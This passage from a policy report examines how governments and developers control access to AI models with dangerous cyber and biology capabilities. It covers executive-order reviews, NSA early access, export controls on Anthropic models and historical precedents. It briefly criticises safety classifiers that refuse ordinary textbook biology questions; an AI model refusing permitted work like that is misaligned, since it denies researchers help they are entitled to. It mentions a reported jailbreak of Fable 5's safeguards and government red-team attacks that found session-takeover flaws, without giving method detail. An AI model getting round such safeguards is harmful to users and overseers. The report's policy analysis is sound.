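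At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought restricted distribution could not work in time, and that countries monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. In March, the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

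The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*. He objected and at first said he would submit it without one, but he applied and got the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's institution challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

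Hosting a model solves part of the problem that made restricted distribution fail in 2012, because scientists never hold a copy they could pass on. But the developer still has to decide who qualifies in dozens of countries. The board failed partly because it needed a list of trusted recipients within weeks and had no way to make one. Developers and governments would do better to agree on such a list, and on who may add to it, before a model makes the list urgent.

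### What researchers object to

Delay can do harm in medicine. During the H5N1 dispute, leading flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A slow approval process could hold up work on a treatment or leave a laboratory without help during an outbreak. Anthropic can fairly say that its broad block let everyone else use Fable sooner, but that does not help the biologists it blocked. A fast route for outbreaks would help them more. A developer could approve public-health laboratories in advance and unlock extra functions when an outbreak begins.

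Many researchers are more annoyed when safeguards block ordinary work. bede.im describes an earlier Claude Opus model refusing test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Developers reply that a classifier has to block some harmless requests to catch the harmful ones that resemble them. That justifies caution about difficult cases in virology, but not refusals to explain textbook material that open-weight models will explain for a few cents. Developers could regularly check which blocked requests the best open models will answer, and stop blocking those where the restricted model adds nothing dangerous.

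Laboratories in poorer countries have the most serious complaint, because they may need the strongest models before anyone else. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa were the first to identify the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and many of the countries where H5N1 infected people in the years before the dispute were poor. But the Rosalind academic plan is open only to US universities, and Anthropic started its life-science programme with American organisations.

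Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists around the world, but biologists who take them are limited to Opus models for now. Price is therefore not the only barrier to access. Developers also find it harder to check an unfamiliar institution abroad, and some countries have few formal biosafety bodies to vouch for a laboratory. The World Health Organization already works with a global network of national flu laboratories and knows their staff and facilities. A developer could start with those laboratories and let them nominate others in their region.

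## Giving the home government access before release

US government officials may want a dangerous-capability model before other users get it so they can measure how dangerous it is, protect government networks with it, or use it for spying and attack. An agreement that promises only "early access" could allow all three uses, although each needs different terms.

| Purpose | Who needs the model | What they need | Suitable terms |
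|---|---|---|---|
| Testing its danger | A small team of specialists | Versions with and without safeguards, for a few weeks | No other use; the developer gets the results |
| Defending government systems | Security staff in many agencies | A permissive version, for as long as they have systems to repair | Much the same as for a bank or a hospital |
| Intelligence or attack | Intelligence agencies and the military | Exploits for flaws that stay secret | A separate contract with legal oversight, starting only after defenders have the model |

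Testers need the most dangerous version of the model, because safeguards can hide what it would do for someone who got past them. That danger is a good reason to keep the team small and the testing period short. The other two purposes of access, defense and intelligence, conflict because defenders want a flaw fixed, while an intelligence agency may want it left open.

A government can test a model that it refuses to buy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks and spies on foreign ones, is part of the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was treating the company as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its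 ban on Mythos in September.

Developers may find it harder to keep the purposes separate by contract. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026) described draft policy language that would let agencies use the technology they buy without conditions from the seller. If the government adopted this language, a developer that objected to offensive use would have to rely on what it still controls, such as which version of the model an agency gets and for how long.

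### The testing agreements

The government's main public testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

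These agreements are voluntary and give CAISI no power to stop a release, but they can still make a product safer. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on websites for its user, and later tested the released version by attacking it. CAISI found two flaws that could let a skilled attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other sites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system, but an agreement that left enough time to try such attacks before launch would protect users better.

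### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together to help secure critical infrastructure.

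The threshold is also secret, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Hiding the test questions can be justified, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But with the threshold hidden too, a company outside the process cannot tell whether its next model will be covered.

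In the text, the 30 days are counted back from release to trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often say, so the government can get access before the defenders. This could shorten the defenders' head start. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a five-month head start let software makers fix 4,500 flaws. If a government review delayed defenders by one month and attackers caught up on the same date, the makers would fix only 3,000. With a three-month review, they would fix none. The review would not delay defenders if it took place while the developer was still finishing its safeguards.

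The order also covers the government's defensive needs separately, in Section 2. That section directs CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention using early access for intelligence or attack. It requires only that access come with "appropriate" rules on use, confidentiality and insider risk, and leaves those rules to a voluntary framework that agencies had 60 days to design.

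Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged, so it is not a promise that the government will never block a release.

### The abandoned May draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

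The draft would have given the government access to a covered model up to 90 days before other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Apart from the length of the wait, BGR finds only one notable change, which is that the signed version adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also calls the signed text nearly identical to the draft that leaked on 22 May. The industry therefore mainly won a shorter wait, which still mattered because 90 days would have taken up about half of a six-month head start.

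Adding the Commerce Department matters because the department runs CAISI, which has the most public experience of testing these models. Under the order, though, the department is only consulted, and the NSA's director makes the decision.

### The GPT-5.6 restriction

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

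OpenAI's own results give the comparison some support. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and OpenAI found that it could identify bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. It did not on its own produce a complete working attack on either browser.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

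The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI gave the government previews for a month, briefly limited access to approved partners and then launched publicly, which is close to the sequence in the order. But nobody has publicly explained what the extra tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything because of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the release safer.

### The unpublished framework

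On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order did not make the framework classified, but an official told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials briefed invited companies. The Morning Dispatch lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

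Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, only a limited number of government employees may use the model. It must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The administration encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

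Logs and small teams are the right protections for a model with its safeguards off. But if the "high-security environment" is a government computer that holds the model's weights, it would be safer to let officials use the model on the developer's servers. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find and makes the review more likely to delay other defenders' access.

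The definition may also be broader than the order's. The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the administration meant to widen the definition.

The framework leaves out open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). A voluntary system could not have done much about Chinese open models anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". But the exemption means the review does not cover models like GLM-5.3, which did more than any closed model to end the defenders' head start.

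It is also unclear who the trusted partners are or how anyone becomes one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) asked which models it covered and who had been able to read it.

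### Later releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test after the framework. In early August OpenAI delayed the model because its own evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and a White House official said the company "voluntarily informed" the administration (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The government then reviewed Astra before its release on 3 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process" and said that it was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

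OpenAI said it limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers because of its own safety policy. There is no public sign that the government approved those testers one by one, as it had with GPT-5.6. Less is known about any review of the November models, GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic were already restricting such models by choice, so the limits on these two are not evidence of government pressure.

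The government has played a clearer role in choosing users for two of Anthropic's programmes, the highest cybersecurity tier and the programme for life scientists. This is the kind of joint selection the order describes, and it continues after a model's launch.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

A licence normally involves a law that forbids an activity without permission, an authority that grants or refuses permission, and a way to challenge a refusal. The dispute is over whether the government can now grant or refuse permission without such a law or a way to challenge a refusal.

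When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The first statement is legally correct. Just Security points out that the administration could create a mandatory licence only by using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

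The second statement does not fit what happened in June. OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the date and the customers at the government's request, while publicly objecting to the arrangement. It may have been legally free to refuse, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department's export order had led Anthropic to take two models offline.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the export order worked as a threat to every other developer, so requests from the White House were no longer purely voluntary. He says the government now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them.

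The government did decide who could use GPT-5.6 early, and it affected when everyone else could. There is much less evidence for the third part of that description, that the government sets standards a model must meet. The known threshold determines which models the government reviews, and no standard for release has become public. Officials may have applied one privately, but Conner does not show that they did.

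The threat is a plausible explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. Axios' source said OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate. In June the law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that early engagement could let them shape the networks of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. The export order may better explain why OpenAI accepted unexpected limits than why it was talking to the government at all.

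Conner also regards the export order as a stark contradiction of the executive order's promise not to create a licence. It did contradict the promise politically, but the two are legally compatible because the promise covers only Section 3 and the Commerce Department acted under different powers. This makes the promise less reassuring to developers than the White House suggests.

Criticism comes from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model (O'Brien). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach (Semafor). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected mainly to the rules being both "secret" and "voluntary" (Fortune, 2026).

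Smaller companies worry that the large developers are helping to write rules that favour themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework's text published. So far the framework probably has little effect on small developers, because it leaves out open models and most less advanced systems. But a small company that catches up would be at a disadvantage, because its rivals would have commented on the rules and would already have a say in who the trusted partners are.

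For 13 days, GPT-5.6 was subject to something close to licensing, but without the deadlines, stated reasons or right of appeal that a licensing system usually provides. Astra's release looks more like what the administration describes, a voluntary review and a delay that the company chose. One case of each is too few to establish a regime. The best test would be a developer that declined the review or released a model over an official objection, but no such case is publicly known. Altman's "of course" suggests that the largest developers do not see refusing as a serious option.

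Some secrecy is compatible with fair rules. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. An October memo from the Federation of American Scientists calls for independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow developers to go to court. The government could adopt the first two proposals immediately, and give written reasons when it asks a company to exclude customers, without helping anyone cheat on the tests.

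### When the first user also exploits flaws

The order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and therefore which models the government can see before other defenders. The NSA is well qualified to decide this because it protects the most sensitive government networks, and few organisations can judge as well whether an exploit would work against a serious target. But it also collects foreign intelligence by breaking into computers, and a flaw is useful for that work only until somebody fixes it.

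An agency with both offensive and defensive missions gains from getting a model first. In 30 days with a powerful model, it could find many flaws in software that its targets use and exploit them before defenders with the same model found and fixed them. It would also have reason to prefer a longer review and fewer trusted partners. Nothing public shows that the NSA has used early access this way. The framework may forbid it, since the order calls for rules on use, but nobody outside the process can check.

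The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for a narrower form of this conflict. Officials use it to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep the flaw secret for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. They drew up the first version by 2010 and revived the process in 2014. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

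The process starts when an agency finds a flaw that is new to it and not publicly known. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object. If they object, specialists from each side try to reach agreement. An Equities Review Board then decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the software maker within seven working days. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it each year.

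The charter groups the criteria under four headings:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to discover it, and whether users would install a fix.
- **Intelligence and operations:** how valuable the flaw is for spying, policing or military action, and whether another method would work as well.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw became public.
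- **International relations:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

These are the right considerations, and the board includes departments that have no interest in keeping flaws for their own use. The published figures are too limited to show how well it works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that went through its internal review. This figure doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or whether the NSA exploited any of the others before disclosing them. The first official annual count covered the 2023 financial year, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Of these, 29 were newly submitted to the process and 10 had been kept in earlier years. The government did not publish how many flaws it was still keeping.

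A government that keeps a software flaw secret can also lose control of the means to exploit it. The NSA reportedly spent more than five years using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. It warned Microsoft only after it had reason to fear that someone had stolen the exploit, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

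Applying the process to flaws that officials find using an unreleased model would raise three further problems. One is that, under the charter, agreements with private companies, including non-disclosure agreements, can restrict what the government discloses. Early access to a model comes with non-disclosure rules, so an agency might argue that these rules cover the flaws it found using the model. The framework should state that the rules protect the developer's secrets and do not apply to flaws in other companies' software.

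A board that negotiates over individual flaws also could not keep up with a model that finds hundreds of them. The 588 new Linux flaws in OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber study are about 15 times as many as the government disclosed in all of 2023.

Annual review would also be far too slow. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stockpile of flaws in a year. At that rate, an agency could reasonably expect most of its secrets to last. At the illustrative rate of 20% a month used earlier for AI-assisted discovery, outsiders would find about 93% within a year. A flaw kept secret would quickly lose its value to the agency, while more and more attackers would find it and could use it against the public.

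Requiring disclosure by default would be better. Anyone in government who finds a software flaw while testing an unreleased model would report it to the software's maker within a few days, directly or through the federal clearinghouse, without asking the board. The same rule should cover weaknesses in the model's safeguards, which an intelligence agency might otherwise keep secret and use as jailbreaks. CAISI followed this practice when it reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

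Intelligence officials could fairly object that they would lose access to some foreign targets and that rival states will not follow the same rule. But the rule would apply only to what the government learns from a developer's voluntary early access. Agencies could still look for flaws with their own tools, or with the model under a separate contract once defenders had it. The existing process would apply to any flaws they found this way.

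To enforce the rule, the government would need to keep testers apart from the people who plan operations. CAISI could run the tests and consult NSA specialists, with a ban on passing findings to the agency's offensive side. An inspector general could use the detailed logs that the framework reportedly requires to compare the flaws found during a review with those reported to software makers, and publish both totals each year.

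## Using export controls to decide who may use a model

The government review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. But on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export law mainly deals with goods, software and technical information that pass from one party to another. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a person abroad who types a question into a model on an American server.

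### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department administers most of these controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the department keeps a list of controlled items. It can require a licence to export an item, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country.

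Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. A chip that can be exported to Canada without a licence may need one for China. Controlled items include physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use other items.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An American company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California may therefore need the same licence it would need to email them to China. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

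Commerce usually imposes controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. A letter takes effect immediately, so buyers have no time to stockpile, but other companies cannot see the reasoning or point out mistakes.

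### What is exported when a foreigner uses a model

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce could try to control.

| What Commerce controls | Whom this affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who could receive a copy, including foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
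| Certain answers | Users who ask for dangerous information | Commerce must identify the controlled items that the answers help with |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not restrict people who use a hosted model. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom may be best able to repair the model's safeguards.

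Controlling a model's answers would address the danger more directly. If a model explains how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the explanation might itself count as "technology" under export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Commerce's June letter did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled items they might help with. The theory that answers are technology also gives no direct reason to stop a foreign accountant from asking for help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need the further argument that the model's safeguards cannot reliably block the dangerous answers.

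Commerce chose the third option, controlling all use, which has the weakest legal support. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to hosted software is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. All three were still on its website when Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) came out. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

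Commerce's best reply is probably that if a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers, a process called distillation, access to the answers may amount to access to the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that BIS does not treat potential access as a release. It adds that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison to object code is convincing for ordinary users, but less so for companies that send millions of requests to copy a model. Commerce could restrict those companies without restricting every foreigner.

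### The rule on model weights

Commerce once had a rule written for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule divided the world into three groups. Nobody could export model weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store the weights, and only in highly secure data centres. The rule exempted open-weight models and did not restrict the use of models through hosted services.

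In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it considered too complex and a burden on innovation, but the rule remained in the regulations. A year later, GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule because ignoring it still carried some legal risk. Commerce did not formally remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

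In June 2026, Commerce still had an export control on model weights but had promised not to enforce it. Enforcing it would have helped keep copies of powerful models out of hostile countries, but would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 on American servers.

The November rule also tightened control over remote use of chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not entirely reverse it. The requirement applies to the export of the chip, which the law clearly covers, so it does not settle the question about hosted models.

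### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an individual licence before it could export or transfer either model to any country or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered deemed exports, and therefore Anthropic's own foreign employees.

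Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Applying for licences was not realistic for a public model with so many users.

Anthropic's other models stayed online. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. This spared some defenders a disruption, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's concern about hacking ability, because Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went offline while some organisations could still use an older model that Anthropic had kept from the public.

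On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government. Legion had been building Fable 5 into its legal software and employed developers in Canada.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had regained access, as reported in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All were American. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, so many members were probably still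 waiting for access.

The more dangerous model therefore came back first. The government could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name, whereas for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Some of the promises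 continued work Anthropic was already doing, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the order achieved.

### The reasons each side gave

In the first letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

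Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

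Anthropic has given the more detailed account of the jailbreak. It later named several weaker models that had reproduced the results, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary. But the government also worried that a foreign intelligence agency might find a better jailbreak than Amazon's. That would be more serious for Fable 5 than for weaker models, because it would expose greater capabilities. This risk justifies testing the safeguards closely, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to act within 90 minutes on a model that officials had been able to test before its launch.

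Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakens the punishment explanation because it shows that officials were also worried about another company's model. But the government still treated Anthropic differently, issuing an order after its launch rather than a request beforehand.

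### What standard applied, and who could review it

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users from listed countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave him some factual basis for using this provision, but knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in the world. That would include a Canadian programmer at a legal software company, who has no obvious connection to the Russian or Chinese agencies that the provision is about.

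The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the House members asked whether Commerce had completed the consultation and public notice required by law before identifying such a technology. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

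Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters do not need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, so an application to export one item may get a wider review than an order that takes a product offline worldwide. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

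Neither letter set a threshold that another developer could use to predict whether its model would be next. In the second, Lutnick wrote only that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place.

Such an order is also hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce ended the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

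Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies consider doing the same, since cooperation may bring faster results. That is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but it may leave the legal question unanswered until the next order.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but the letter "standardless", and concluded that Congress should set standards and a process. He is right about the missing standard. His view of the legal basis now looks slightly generous. Bloomberg published the letter the day after he wrote, and it showed that Commerce had used a provision about particular countries to bar everyone.

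The lack of a standard matters more because officials may use the power again. Kessler, who administers the export controls, told the hearing that developers who skip the process in the June executive order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. That statement supports Adam Conner's argument that export controls make the voluntary review less voluntary.

### What happened with encryption

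The United States had earlier tried to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. Until late 1996, it treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market products only if they used short, 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser by trying possible keys on spare computers for about eight days.

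The controls had a real purpose, because strong encryption makes it harder for intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. But they also left honest foreign customers with weak security, and foreign companies could sell stronger products. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also challenged the controls in court, arguing that the licence requirement restricted free speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time technical review. The government kept its bans on embargoed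 countries and let people publish source code online if they notified it.

The weak encryption designed to meet the old export limits caused trouble for much longer. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on it, because nobody had removed it from the software.

Encryption controls failed largely because foreigners could get equivalent encryption elsewhere. A control on a hosted model can work better for a time, since the developer can withdraw access and few competitors may have anything similar. But it won't work for long if open-weight models catch up in about half a year. A control on a model should therefore end when comparable models become freely available, and officials should have to check regularly for such models.

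### What happened with intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013, its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

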